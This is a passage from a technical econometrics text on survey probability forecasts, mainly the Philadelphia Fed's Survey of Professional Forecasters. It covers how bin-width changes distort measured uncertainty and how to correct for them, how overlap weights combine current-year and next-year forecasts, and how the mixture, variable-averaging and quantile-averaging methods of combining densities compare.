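| −3.0 to −0.1 | 3 | −1.5 to −0.1 | 1.5 |
| −6.0 to −3.1 | 3 | −3.0 to −1.6 | 1.5 |
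| −12.0 to −6.1 | 6 | −5.1 to −3.1 | about 2 |
| below −12.0 | open | below −5.1 | open |

The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2024 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024) was a little too strong in warning that comparisons with the previous round were "not possible". The old and new growth bins share the edges 7, 4, 2.5, 1.5, 0 and −3, so an analyst can still compare the probability of growth below each of those values. The Philadelphia Fed was still using 11 growth bins in the third quarter of 2026 and announced no new change.

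The core CPI and core PCE questions have had the same ten half-point bins since they began in 2007Q1. The GDP price question has also used these bins since 2014.

Knüppel and Pavlova think the organisers narrowed the bins in 1992 and 2014 because the preceding years had been calm, and widened the growth bins in 2020 to cover the swings in growth during the lockdowns. If so, the bins tend to be wider when uncertainty is higher, which makes their effect hard to separate from real changes in the forecasters' views.

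### Faulty rounds and changed targets

In the first-quarter rounds of 1985 and 1986, the questionnaire mistakenly asked for annual point forecasts for the previous and current years instead of the current and next years. The Philadelphia Fed suspects that the histograms in those two rounds have the same error, but it has found no document that confirms or rules this out. Researchers usually leave out both rounds. An analyst could check whether the histograms are very narrow, as they should be for a year that has already ended, but with bins two percentage points wide, a histogram for the current year can look much the same.

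Knüppel and Pavlova exclude the two rounds from their series. For a later calculation that needs complete years, they fill the gaps with values predicted from the neighbouring rounds. (That part of their text dates the gaps to 1984Q1 and 1985Q1, which does not match the documentation or their own earlier pages.)

The same error affected the annual point forecasts of 1990Q1, but the histograms in that round refer to the correct years. The next round, 1990Q2, has a different weakness. The Philadelphia Fed had just taken over the survey and sent out the form a quarter late. It asked for answers only from people with a written record of what they had forecast three months earlier, and nine replied.

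Before 1981Q3 the histograms usually covered the current year, but in 14 rounds, mostly fourth-quarter ones, they covered the following year instead. The early output histograms are for nominal GNP, which includes inflation, so researchers can't use them to extend a real growth series further back. In 1992Q1 the survey switched from GNP to GDP and also halved the width of its bins, so a jump in the growth histograms in that quarter could in principle come from either change.

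### Changes in the ECB survey

The ECB has mostly changed the range its grids cover, as it did for growth in 2009. Its data codes include bottom bins starting at 0, −1 and −6 percent.

The codes also show that some grids have different edges. One grid contains a bin from 0.5 to 0.9, while another has bins from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 1.2. If the second grid continued upwards, it would have a bin from 1.8 to 2.2, with 2.0 in the middle, whereas on the first grid 2.0 is an edge. All these closed bins are half a point wide, so changing widths are mainly a problem for US data. For ECB data, the analyst has to watch the edges and the open bins. The ECB's codes contain the limits of each range, which makes them harder to misread than a numbered column.

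### Misread columns, lost detail and changed answers

The US data files identify bins by column number, but the bin a column represents depends on the survey date. Column 6 of the price file now holds the probability of inflation between 1.5 and 1.9 percent. In the rounds from 1992 to 2013 it held the probability of 3.0 to 3.9 percent, and from 1985Q2 to 1991 it held the probability of anything below 2 percent. The Philadelphia Fed refers users to the documentation for changes in the variable's definition on its download page for the price histograms (*Data Files*).

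Suppose an analyst applies the 1992–2013 bin edges to the 2026Q1 price consensus. Each old edge is exactly twice the corresponding new one, so the mean for 2026 doubles from 2.73 to 5.45 percent and the standard deviation from 0.62 to 1.24, an error too large to miss.

The growth bin added in 2009Q2 can cause a less obvious error. Before that round, column 11 of the growth file was the top bin for the next year. Since then it has been the bottom bin for the current year, and the next year starts in column 12. An analyst who still reads columns 11 to 20 as the next-year histogram puts each probability one bin too low, which lowers the mean by about a point and hardly affects the spread. Using the wrong price bin edges around 1985 has a similar effect, but shifts the mean by two points. An analyst can catch most such mistakes by checking that each year's probabilities add up to 100 and that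 their mean is near the panel's point forecast for that year.

Wide bins also hide detail, even when the analyst uses the right edges. Suppose two forecasters both have normal distributions centred on 3 percent, one with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other of 0.4. On the price grid of the late 1980s, both would put about 99 percent or more in the bin from 2.0 to 3.9 and would probably write 100. The triangle method would then give both a standard deviation of 0.41, and no later calculation could recover the difference from those answers. With half-point bins, the first would write about 50 and 50, and the second roughly 10, 40, 40 and 10.

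The examples so far assume that forecasters have a distribution in mind and report it in whatever bins they are given. Knüppel and Pavlova note that virtually all studies of the survey make this assumption, and they cite a finding that casts doubt on it. When the price bins became half as wide in 2014, the average number of bins given some probability rose only from four to five, when under this assumption it should have roughly doubled.

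The expected number of half-point bins is closer to seven than eight, because a distribution often covers only part of its outermost bins. A range of length *L* placed at random on bins of width *w* touches *L*/*w* + 1 of them on average. Four one-point bins therefore suggest a range of about 3 points, which would touch seven half-point bins. Forecasters used five, which suggests a range of about 2 points. By this rough estimate, the stated distributions narrowed by a third within a single quarter.

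### The break of 2014

A sudden fall in measured uncertainty could also mean that forecasters really had become more confident about inflation. Knüppel and Pavlova test this with the core CPI and core PCE questions, whose bins did not change. The same panel answers all three questions on the same form, so a general rise in confidence about inflation, or a change in who was answering, should show up in the core measures too.

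They use individual histograms from 1981Q3 to 2025Q1 for GDP prices and growth, and from 2007Q1 for the core measures, with 31 to 34 forecasters in an average round. They compute each histogram's variance with the curve fits described in the previous section, average the variances across respondents and take the square root. The resulting measure of uncertainty has four large jumps, all on dates when the bin widths changed. Uncertainty about GDP prices fell in 1992Q1 and 2014Q1, and uncertainty about growth fell in 1992Q1 and rose in 2020Q2.

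For the three inflation measures, they then searched the years from 2007 to 2025 for lasting shifts, using a test by Bai and Perron that looks for breaks without being told when to expect them. To allow for the shrinking horizon, they first removed the average for each quarter of the year. The test found these breaks:

| Measured uncertainty about | Current year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| GDP prices | 2014Q1 | 2014Q1 |
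| Core CPI | none | 2009Q4 and 2020Q2 |
| Core PCE | none | 2009Q4 and 2020Q2 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2014 break spans seven quarters, while the intervals for the core breaks span 13 to 20 quarters. The first core break falls in 2009Q4, the earliest date the test could detect, so the true shift may have come earlier.

Inflation itself did not become steadier in 2014 either. Knüppel and Pavlova predicted each quarter's inflation from the previous quarter's and tested the size of the errors for breaks. They found no breaks for GDP prices, one for core CPI (2020Q2), and two for core PCE (2010Q3 and 2020Q2).

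Their last test is for a change in core uncertainty at the start of 2014. Two core measures, four survey quarters and two target years give 16 series, each with separate averages before and after that date. The test rejects the hypothesis that all 16 differences are zero in samples starting in 2007 or 2008, or ending in 2024. The sample from 2010 to 2019 shows the least sign of a change. Its p-value is 0.74, so differences at least this large would turn up about three times in four if nothing had changed, and the average difference is 0.011 percentage points.

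This doesn't prove that uncertainty was constant, because each of the 16 series has only ten observations in that sample, and Knüppel and Pavlova chose the sample for its high p-value. But the core measures are a good comparison group, because it is hard to think of an event that would have made forecasters much surer about GDP prices in one particular quarter without affecting their answers about core inflation.

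### How strongly measured spread depends on bin width

Knüppel and Pavlova summarise the dependence in one equation:

measured spread = *c* × width^γ

Here *c* is the measured spread with one-point bins, and the exponent γ is an elasticity, so a 1 percent increase in bin width raises the measured spread by about γ percent. They choose this form because one change of width is enough to determine its single unknown.

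In logarithms the equation becomes ln(spread) = ln *c* + γ ln(width). The width was 1 until the end of 2013 and 0.5 afterwards, so the regression amounts to comparing the average log spread in the two periods:

γ = (average log spread before − average log spread after) / ln 2

For 2010 to 2019 the difference is about 0.39. Dividing it by ln 2, which is 0.693, gives a γ of about 0.56. Halving the bin width therefore multiplies the measured spread by 0.5^0.56, or 0.68, and doubling it multiplies the spread by 1.47. The fall of about a third from halving agrees with the rough estimate from the number of bins.

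If γ were 0, the bins' width would not affect the spread, as when forecasters copy a fixed distribution onto the grid. If γ were 1, the spread would be proportional to the width, as when forecasters put the same percentages, say 20, 65 and 15, in three neighbouring bins around their point forecast, however wide the bins are. The estimate has a standard error of 0.028, so both values are more than 15 standard errors away. Forecasters' actual behaviour was between the two, since they used one more bin after the change, whereas copying a fixed distribution would have required about three more and repeating the same percentages would have required none.

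An average elasticity of 0.56 could come from two groups of forecasters, one that copies faithfully and one that ignores the width. To check, Knüppel and Pavlova estimated a separate elasticity for each of the 46 forecasters who answered both before and after the change. The estimates form a single hump around an average of 0.64, with no clusters near 0 and 1. A few fall outside the range from 0 to 1, probably because some forecasters gave very few answers.

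The separate estimates for the eight horizons range from 0.49 to 0.67. They are somewhat higher for the current year than for the next, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.60). Some difference would make sense, because current-year answers often use only one bin, and the triangle's spread is then proportional to the bin's width by construction.

The elasticity thus combines the forecasters' reaction with some effects of the fitting method, and it is specific to the method that Knüppel and Pavlova used. With the midpoint method, forecasters would appear to react to a change in bin width even if they reported their beliefs exactly. For a true standard deviation of 0.5, that method gives on average about 0.58 with one-point bins and 0.52 with half-point bins. This 10 percent fall corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.15.

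Knüppel and Pavlova also cite an experiment with households by Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023). In the version closest to the 2014 change, halving the bin width cut the measured standard deviation from 3.08 to 1.84, an elasticity of 0.74. The elasticity differed in other versions, but none supports a value of zero.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose the panel's average spread for GDP prices was 0.60 in the last years of one-point bins and 0.50 in the first years of half-point bins. A researcher would explain this drop quite differently depending on which remedy they used for the change in bins.

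| Remedy | Main assumption | Change in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fit each round with its own edges | Answers do not depend on bin width | Fall of 17 percent |
| Merge narrow bins into wide ones | Wider bins only lose detail | Still a fall |
| Use only rounds with one bin width | That period is enough for the question | No comparison possible |
| Dummy variable for each bin design | True uncertainty has the same average under every design | None |
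| Elasticity adjustment | One γ holds for all periods and horizons | Rise of 23 percent |

Rich and Tracy, in a study published in 2010, merged bins to make the grids match. An analyst adds the probabilities for 3.0–3.4 and 3.5–3.9, for example, and treats the sum as the probability respondents would have given for 3.0–3.9. Merging can't restore probability that respondents would have placed further out if they had seen wider bins. When the 2026 consensus is merged into one-point bins, its standard deviation rises only from 0.62 to 0.66 by the midpoint method and stays at 0.60 with Sheppard's correction. By contrast, the elasticity implies that individual forecasters would have reported spreads 47 percent larger on a one-point grid.

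Merging bins also requires edges that are the same from year to year. The price bins used since 1992 share five edges, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent. The growth bins used since 1981 share only two, at 0 and 4 percent, and in the 2026Q1 survey 89 percent of the consensus probability for 2026 growth fell between them. Knüppel and Pavlova therefore rule out merging for growth data after 2020.

Restricting the sample to a single bin width, as Engelberg, Manski and Williams did, requires no theory of how forecasters respond. The price question has 88 rounds with one bin width from 1992 to 2013 and 52 with another from 2014 to the end of 2026. The growth question has 113 rounds with one-point bins, but only 16 with the pandemic grid and 11 with the present one. Someone who needs a long recent series for inflation could use the core measures, which have 80 rounds on an unchanged grid, if Q4/Q4 core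 inflation suits the purpose. Even with an unchanged grid, only changes over time are comparable, because the level of the spread still depends on the bin width. This matters when the analyst compares it with the spread from a model.

Liu and Sheng (2019) regressed individual uncertainty on dummy variables, one for each version of the form, and used the residuals. This removes the jumps, but also any real difference between the periods. In the example, the regression treats the whole fall from 0.60 to 0.50 as an effect of the new bins. For growth, a dummy for 2020Q2 to 2024Q1 would remove much of the extra uncertainty of the pandemic. The residuals are centred on zero, so the analyst can't compare them with a standard deviation from any other source.

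The elasticity adjustment preserves both the level and real changes between periods, so it is the most useful of these methods for a long series, but it also relies most heavily on one estimate.

### Correcting a spread

To convert a measured spread to a one-point basis, the analyst multiplies it by width^(−γ). For half-point bins the factor is 0.5^(−0.56), or 1.47, and for two-point bins it is 0.68. A spread of 0.54 measured in half-point bins becomes

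0.54 × 1.47 = 0.80

The one-point width is only a reference. Knüppel and Pavlova chose it because it leaves the price data from 1992 to 2013 unchanged. With two-point bins as the reference, every figure in the series would be 47 percent higher and the ups and downs would be the same. The value 0.80 estimates what the panel would have reported on a one-point grid, which may differ from how uncertain its members really are. (On average the adjusted spreads are still too small at the longer horizons when compared with forecast errors, as a later section explains.)

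The formula applies to the average individual spread. The variance of a consensus histogram also includes disagreement among forecasters. Knüppel and Pavlova assume that bin width does not affect the forecasters' means, so only the individual part needs correcting. Their reason is that forecasters tend to keep their means close to their point forecasts.

Suppose the standard deviation of 0.54 came from a consensus whose variance, 0.2925, is the sum of an average individual variance of 0.2025 and disagreement of 0.09. The factor squared is 2.17, which raises the average individual variance to 0.44. Adding the 0.09 for disagreement gives a total variance of 0.53, so the corrected standard deviation is 0.73. Applying the factor to the whole consensus standard deviation would give 0.80, which is too high.

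The growth histograms since 2020Q2 have no single width to put into the formula. Knüppel and Pavlova compute each histogram's spread twice, once with the actual bins and once as if all the closed bins were one point wide, and use the ratio of the panel's two average spreads as the effective width. This works because the number of bins stayed at 11. In symbols, with σ for the actual spread and σ₁ for the spread on the imaginary one-point grid, the effective width is σ/σ₁, and the adjusted spread is

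σ × (σ/σ₁)^(−0.56) = σ^0.44 × σ₁^0.56

This is a weighted geometric average of the two spreads. The next table shows the calculation for two invented answers, using bin midpoints for simplicity. The first forecaster puts a 20 percent probability on growth of 0.0 to 1.4 percent, 60 percent on 1.5 to 2.4, and 20 percent on 2.5 to 3.9. The second, answering in the spring of 2020, puts 25 percent on −12.0 to −6.1, 50 percent on −6.0 to −3.1, and 25 percent on −3.0 to −0.1.

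| | Actual spread | Spread on one-point grid | Effective width | Adjusted spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.79 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Spring 2020 | 2.68 | 0.71 | 3.79 | 1.27 |

The effective width depends on where the probability lies, so it varies from round to round and between the two target years. During the pandemic it was larger for the current year, because respondents put more of that year's probability in the wide outer bins. The survey narrowed some bins in 2024Q2, but this barely changed the effective width, because about 90 percent of the probability was in the three central bins, which kept their widths.

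The correction changes the estimated history of uncertainty. In the raw data, GDP-price uncertainty since 2020 looks low by historical standards. After the correction, it is above average, and the years before 1992 look at most slightly more uncertain than later years. Growth uncertainty still reaches a record during the pandemic, but by a much smaller margin.

### How far to trust the correction

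Knüppel and Pavlova estimate the elasticity γ from the 2014 break, so the disappearance of that break after the correction is not evidence for their method. The jumps of 1992 provide a better test, because they used no data from that period to estimate γ. The correction removes the visible jump in both prices and growth. The test is informal, since they judge the result from the plotted series. The number of bins also rose from six to ten in the same round, and they assume that this had no effect of its own.

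The 2014 change has a similar complication. Because the number of bins stayed at ten, halving their width also halved the range covered by the closed bins, from 0–8 percent to 0–4 percent. If forecasters take the range on the form as a hint about which outcomes are plausible, part of the measured effect comes from the range, and γ would be wrong for a change in width alone.

The assumption that true uncertainty was constant from 2010 to 2019 matters more than the standard error suggests. If forecasters became 10 percent less uncertain after 2013, the bins explain less of the fall, γ drops to 0.41, and the correction changes 0.54 to 0.72. If they became 10 percent more uncertain, γ is 0.70 and the correction changes 0.54 to 0.88. The core measures rose slightly on average, so any resulting bias probably makes the γ estimate of 0.56 slightly too low. Knüppel and Pavlova also tried other samples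 in which their test had found no change in core uncertainty, and got values from 0.47 to 0.58. However, all of these samples contain the same single change of bins, and the standard errors are probably too small because they come from ordinary least squares, which treats successive rounds as independent.

The evidence is weakest for growth. The growth bins never changed at a time when true uncertainty was demonstrably steady, so Knüppel and Pavlova use the elasticity estimated for prices. The 1992 test suggests that this works tolerably for bins between one and two points wide. In 2020 some bins were three or six points wide, well outside the range the estimate covers.

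The effective width also depends partly on the forecast it is used to correct. A forecaster who puts probability in the outer bins because a deep recession has become possible gets a larger effective width, and the correction then shrinks that forecaster's spread. In the spring 2020 example, it removes more than half of the spread, and the data don't show how much of that was genuine uncertainty. For growth in 2020 and 2021, a cautious analyst would report both the raw and the corrected figures.

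### Rescaling a whole distribution

Knüppel and Pavlova adjust standard deviations, but a one-year-ahead density needs a corrected distribution. The obvious extension is to stretch the fitted curve around its mean. If μ is the mean and *k* the correction factor, each value *y* moves to

μ + *k*(*y* − μ)

and keeps its cumulative probability. The mean and the skewness stay the same, and the standard deviation grows by the factor *k*. With individual data, it is best to stretch each respondent's curve around that person's own mean and then average the curves. This leaves disagreement alone, as in the calculation that gave 0.73.

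The extension adds the untested assumption that the tails stretch in the same proportion as the centre. Forecasters who respond to narrower bins by leaving the outermost ones empty may shrink their tails proportionally more than the centre.

The correction also makes the largest difference in the tails. For a normal distribution with a mean of 2.7 percent and a standard deviation of 0.54, the probability of inflation above 4 percent is 0.8 percent. Correcting the standard deviation to 0.80 raises that probability to about 5 percent, and the alternative corrections of 0.72 and 0.88 give a range of 3.5 to 7 percent. An analyst who uses the density to judge the risk of high inflation should show results for several values of γ, including zero.

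## Weighting the current-year and next-year forecasts by overlap

After fitting the curves and correcting for the bins, the analyst has two distributions from each survey round, one for the current calendar year and one for the next. The coming four quarters usually fall partly in each year. The simplest way to combine the two forecasts is to weight each by its year's share of those four quarters. Researchers have long used these overlap weights on point forecasts, with mixed results. For densities of annual-average growth, the same weights give a distribution that is much too narrow.

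### The monthly and quarterly rules

For a monthly survey, let *k* be the number of months left in the current year, including the present one. The one-year-ahead forecast is then

(*k*/12) × current-year forecast + ((12 − *k*)/12) × next-year forecast

Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, applied this rule to individual forecasts from Consensus Economics, a London firm that polls forecasters every month. In their November 2008 example, the forecast for 2008 gets a weight of 2/12 and the forecast for 2009 a weight of 10/12.

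For a survey taken in quarter *q*, the quarterly weights are (5 − *q*)/4 for the current-year forecast and (*q* − 1)/4 for the next-year forecast. *Estimating Fundamental Cross-Section Dispersion from Fixed-Event Forecasts* (Dovern and Fritsche, 2008) used these weights for the US survey.

| Survey round | Coming four quarters | Weight on current year | Weight on next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Q1 to Q4 of this year | 1 | 0 |
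| Second quarter | Q2 to Q1 of next year | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Third quarter | Q3 to Q2 of next year | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fourth quarter | Q4 to Q3 of next year | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each window starts right after the last quarter with published data. Some researchers start it one quarter later, after the survey quarter, which gives current-year weights of 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0.

The rule relies on several assumptions:

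- Growth is even within each calendar year, so half of the year accounts for half of its growth.
- The calendar-year figure measures growth inside that year, as a Q4/Q4 rate does.
- It makes no difference how much of the current year's growth the statistical office has already published.
- The same people answer both questions, and their two answers are consistent with each other.

The first assumption fails whenever the early part of the year was unusual. Suppose prices rose at an annual rate of 5 percent in each of the first two quarters, and a forecaster in August expects 2 percent in every later quarter. The forecaster's Q4/Q4 forecasts are about 3.5 percent for this year and 2 percent for next year. The overlap rule averages them to 2.75 percent, although the forecaster expects 2 percent inflation over the next four quarters.

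With Q4/Q4 forecasts, the analyst can avoid this error by first subtracting the growth that has already happened. The two quarters at 5 percent account for about 2.5 points of the 3.5, which leaves 1 point for the rest of the year. Adding half of next year's 2 percent, or 1 point, gives the correct 2 percent.

### Tests on point forecasts

The US survey is well suited to testing the rule because respondents also give quarterly point forecasts, which researchers can use to calculate the true one-year-ahead forecast.

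To measure disagreement, Dovern and Fritsche calculated the standard deviation across forecasters of the overlap-weighted forecasts and of the true one-year-ahead forecasts for each round up to the mid-2000s. The correlation between the two series was 0.82 for GDP growth, 0.92 for inflation, 0.83 for the unemployment rate and 0.89 for the Treasury bill rate. Dovern and colleagues cite these results in defence of the rule. For inflation, however, the standard deviation of the next-year forecasts alone did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.94. The weighting helped more with GDP growth, where the next-year forecasts alone had a correlation of only 0.61.

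The rule can track disagreement well but still produce inaccurate forecasts. Price (2016), commenting on *Approximating fixed-horizon forecasts using fixed-event forecasts*, reports that Hubert found a correlation of only 0.5 between the overlap-weighted forecasts and the true ones.

The most detailed comparison is Yetman's (2018) *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, which uses individual US forecasts of consumer price inflation from 1990 to early 2017. The calendar-year forecasts in this data set are Q4/Q4 rates, so they meet the second assumption above, and the errors come mainly from the other assumptions.

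In some rounds the two kinds of forecast should agree exactly. For example, the first-quarter forecast for the current year should match the four quarterly forecasts for that year. Yetman found average differences of less than 0.1 percentage points in these cases, due to rounding and inconsistent answers. When the rule blended forecasts for two years, the mean absolute error was about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, or roughly 10 percent of the average inflation rate.

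The variance of the approximate forecasts also differed significantly from that of the true forecasts in nine of 16 comparisons. It was too large in some cases and too small in others, so no single correction factor would work.

Yetman measured persistence by regressing each person's forecast on the same person's forecast a year earlier. Using the rule changed the coefficient significantly in about half of cases. In one set of fourth-quarter forecasts, it was 0.32 with the rule and 0.15 without it. Economists often take persistent inflation forecasts as a sign that people doubt the central bank's target, but here the rule alone could produce that persistence. The distortion also changed by up to 0.3 between the two halves of the sample, about the size of the persistence itself.

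The errors were largest around recessions. In one comparison for 2001, the median approximate forecast was 0.6 points above the true median, and the middle halves of the two distributions did not overlap. The gaps were of similar size in 2007–2009. Dovern and colleagues argue that the approximation error is harmless in their regressions as long as it is unrelated to the explanatory variables. That condition may not hold for one of their main findings, that disagreement about growth rises in recessions. Yetman's result concerns the level of inflation forecasts, though, so it does not show that their finding is wrong.

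Yetman proposes a partial fix, which assumes that forecasters rely more on a long-run anchor, such as the inflation target, the further ahead they look. At a horizon of *k* months, the anchor gets a weight of 1 − e^(−*k*/*b*) and the latest inflation rate gets the rest. The constant *b* controls how quickly the anchor takes over. The weight on the current-year forecast then simplifies to

(e^(*k*/*b*) − 1) / (e^(12/*b*) − 1)

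For very large *b*, the weight on the current-year forecast is the usual *k*/12. With *b* = 12 and six months left in the year (*k* = 6), the weight is 0.38 instead of 0.50, so the next-year forecast counts for more.

Yetman estimated *b* separately for the 65 forecasters who had answered at least 20 times and got values from 1.4 to 76.8. The new weights reduced the mean absolute error by 13 percent and the mean squared error by 21 percent, and brought the variances closer to the true ones. The gap from true persistence shrank by only 5 percent on average and widened in five of the eight cases.

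### Weights that minimise the approximation error

In *Approximating Fixed-Horizon Forecasts Using Fixed-Event Forecasts*, Knüppel and Vladu (2016) also shift weight to the next-year forecast, but by much more. The calendar-year forecasts they use are for annual-average growth, which violates the second assumption above.

They write the target and both calendar-year rates as weighted sums of the same monthly growth rates. Let **G** be the list of monthly rates, **a** the weights that produce the target, and **b**₀ and **b**₁ the weights that produce the current-year and next-year rates. If the current-year forecast gets the weight *w*, the approximation error is

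[**a** − *w***b**₀ − (1 − *w*)**b**₁]′**G**

The expected square of this error is a quadratic function of *w*. With **M** = **a** − **b**₁, **N** = **b**₁ − **b**₀ and **Ω** for the covariance matrix of **G**, it is smallest at

*w** = −(**M**′**ΩN**) / (**N**′**ΩN**)

**G** contains the forecaster's predictions for future months. If growth is independent from month to month, the best prediction for every future month is the long-run average. Since this average is constant, only the months with published data contribute to the error.

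The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a third-quarter round of the US survey, using quarters instead of months. Five quarters with published data enter the current-year forecast, with weights of ¼, ½, ¾, 1 and ¾. The last of them, the second quarter of this year, also enters the next-year forecast with a weight of ¼. None of these quarters belongs in a forecast of the coming four. If quarterly growth has variance *s*², the expected squared error is

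*s*² [1.875*w*² + (¼ + ½*w*)²]

The error is smallest at *w* = −1/17, or about −0.06. It is 0.72*s*² with the overlap weight of ½, and 0.06*s*² if the analyst ignores the current-year forecast.

Knüppel and Vladu's own weights for Consensus Economics forecasts are similar. They use the later window, which starts after the quarter of the survey.

| Survey month | Overlap weight on current year | Best weight, inflation | Best weight, GDP growth |
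|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| June | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| September | 0.25 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| December | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

In these four months, Consensus Economics also publishes quarterly forecasts, so Knüppel and Vladu could compare both approximations with the true one-year-ahead forecasts. Their data cover 12 countries and the euro area, starting in 1989 for about half of them and ending in 2015. On average, the mean squared error with the new weights was 42 percent of the error under the overlap rule for inflation and 38 percent for GDP growth. The improvement was largest in June, when the ratio was about a fifth for inflation and a tenth for growth. In December the two methods use almost the same weights and perform about equally well.

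Both methods understate disagreement, because part of every current-year forecast consists of published data that all forecasters share. The overlap rule puts more weight on that part. It understated the standard deviation across forecasters by 0.13 points for inflation and 0.15 for growth, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 under the new weights. The two methods were about equally good at tracking changes in disagreement about growth.

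Price questions the assumption that monthly growth is independent, noting that a monthly estimate of UK GDP shows clear autocorrelation. Knüppel and Vladu find that persistence hardly affects the gains unless it is very strong. The estimates they cite for GDP growth range from −0.85 to almost 1, so its strength remains uncertain. Still, the comparison with the true forecasts tests the weights directly, however strong the persistence is. In the journal version of *Approximating Fixed‐Horizon Forecasts Using Fixed‐Event Forecasts* (2025), Knüppel and Vladu still describe the gains as sizeable. Their replication data (2024) include code for calculating the weights for other pairs of forecasts.

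For an annual-average point forecast, the next-year figure alone is usually better than an overlap-weighted average. Ganics and colleagues point out that these results do not carry over to densities. A negative weight can produce negative probabilities, and Knüppel and Vladu chose their weights to match a mean, without regard to the spread.

### Three ways to combine two densities

Unlike two point forecasts, two distributions can be averaged with equal weights in several ways. Suppose that in August the overlap weights are ½ and ½. The current-year density is normal with a mean of 3.0 percent and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the next-year density is normal with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

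The first method is to average the probabilities, which gives a mixture, or linear pool. The current-year density puts 0.6 percent below 2.0 and the next-year density puts 30.9 percent there, so the mixture puts 15.7 percent there. With weight *w* on the current year, means μ₀ and μ₁, and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the mixture has

mean = *w*μ₀ + (1 − *w*)μ₁

variance = *w*σ₀² + (1 − *w*)σ₁² + *w*(1 − *w*)(μ₀ − μ₁)²

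The last term is the extra spread due to the distance between the means, just as disagreement adds spread to a consensus histogram. In the example, the variance is 0.08 + 0.32 + 0.09 = 0.49, and the standard deviation is 0.70.

Another method is to average the two random variables. The analyst treats this year's growth and next year's growth as two uncertain numbers and finds the distribution of their average. Its variance is

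*w*²σ₀² + (1 − *w*)²σ₁² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*σ₀σ₁

where *r* is the correlation between them. With *r* = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.53. It would be 0.45 with no correlation and 0.60 with perfect correlation. The US survey does not ask about this correlation, so the analyst has to assume a value.

The analyst can also average quantiles, which are the values at a given cumulative probability. The 10th percentiles of the two densities are 2.49 and 1.37, so the 10th percentile of the combination is 1.93. Repeating this at every percentile gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.60, the average of the two densities' standard deviations, 0.4 and 0.8. For normal distributions, averaging quantiles gives the same result as averaging two perfectly correlated variables.

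| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability below 2.0 | Probability above 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 2.7 | 0.70 | 15.7% | 1.4% |
| Average of variables, correlation 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.53 | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| Average of quantiles | 2.7 | 0.60 | 12.2% | 1.5% |

All three have the same mean, so a test based on point forecasts cannot distinguish them. The mixture is also skewed. Its median is 2.8, above its mean, because the wider of the two densities has the lower mean.

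The mixture is the standard choice in the general literature on combining forecasts. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites a 2019 review which argues that most applications still focus on it. But Hora proved in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated densities is uncalibrated, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends this result to other ways of combining forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the mixture is too wide because the distance between the means adds to its variance. This can help if the original forecasts were too narrow.

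Averaging quantiles never gives a larger variance than mixing. It also preserves the shape if both densities belong to a family such as the normal, as *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes. But if the original forecasts are too narrow, the average of their quantiles can be too narrow. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) therefore proposes a compromise between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles.

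These results apply to several forecasts of the same outcome, such as two economists' densities for growth in 2027. The current-year and next-year densities forecast two different outcomes, and the target is a third outcome. So Hora's theorem does not imply that an overlap mixture is too wide, and the calculation below shows that it is usually too narrow.

The coming four quarters include parts of both years, but a mixture treats growth over those quarters as equal to either this year's growth or next year's, chosen at random. Averaging the variables is closer to the reasoning behind the point-forecast rule, but it gives the smallest spread of the three in the example.

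The mixture's main advantage is convenience. The two columns of the US form have the same bins, so an analyst can mix the reported probabilities before fitting any curve. If the same people answer both questions, the order of averaging across forecasters and across years also doesn't matter, though it does with quantiles.

### When a mixture has two peaks

A mixture of two normal densities has two peaks if the means are far enough apart. With equal weights and equal standard deviations, this happens when the means are more than two standard deviations apart. In the August example, the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.8, and a second peak appears only when the means are more than about 1.3 points apart. They are 0.6 points apart, so the mixture has one peak and a long left tail.

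The two forecasts can be farther apart in recessions. Suppose that forecasters in August expect growth of −2.0 percent this year and 1.5 percent next year, with the same standard deviations as before. The mixture then has peaks near −2.0 and 1.5. At the mixture's mean of −0.25, the density is less than a tenth of its height at the lower peak.

Two peaks make sense if forecasters see two scenarios, such as a quick recovery and a long slump. In this example, they come from something else. The forecasters may all expect the same recovery, in which case growth over a window that covers the end of the slump and the start of the recovery could well be near −0.25 percent. The mixture treats this value as very unlikely. Averaging the quantiles would give a single peak there. Before reading two peaks as two scenarios, then, an analyst should check whether they were already present in either year's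 histogram. (The next section includes a real case from 2009.)

### What annual-average growth measures

For GDP growth and GDP prices, the US grids cover annual-average growth, which is a weighted sum of seven quarterly rates. The weights, given in the first section, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each divided by 4. Four-quarter growth is the unweighted sum of four quarterly rates.

The next table shows what happens in a third-quarter round, when the overlap rule takes half of each forecast.

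| Quarter | Current-year growth | Next-year growth | Half of each | Coming four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year Q2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Last year Q3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Last year Q4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| This year Q1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| This year Q2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| This year Q3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| This year Q4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Next year Q1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
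| Next year Q2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Next year Q3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Next year Q4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

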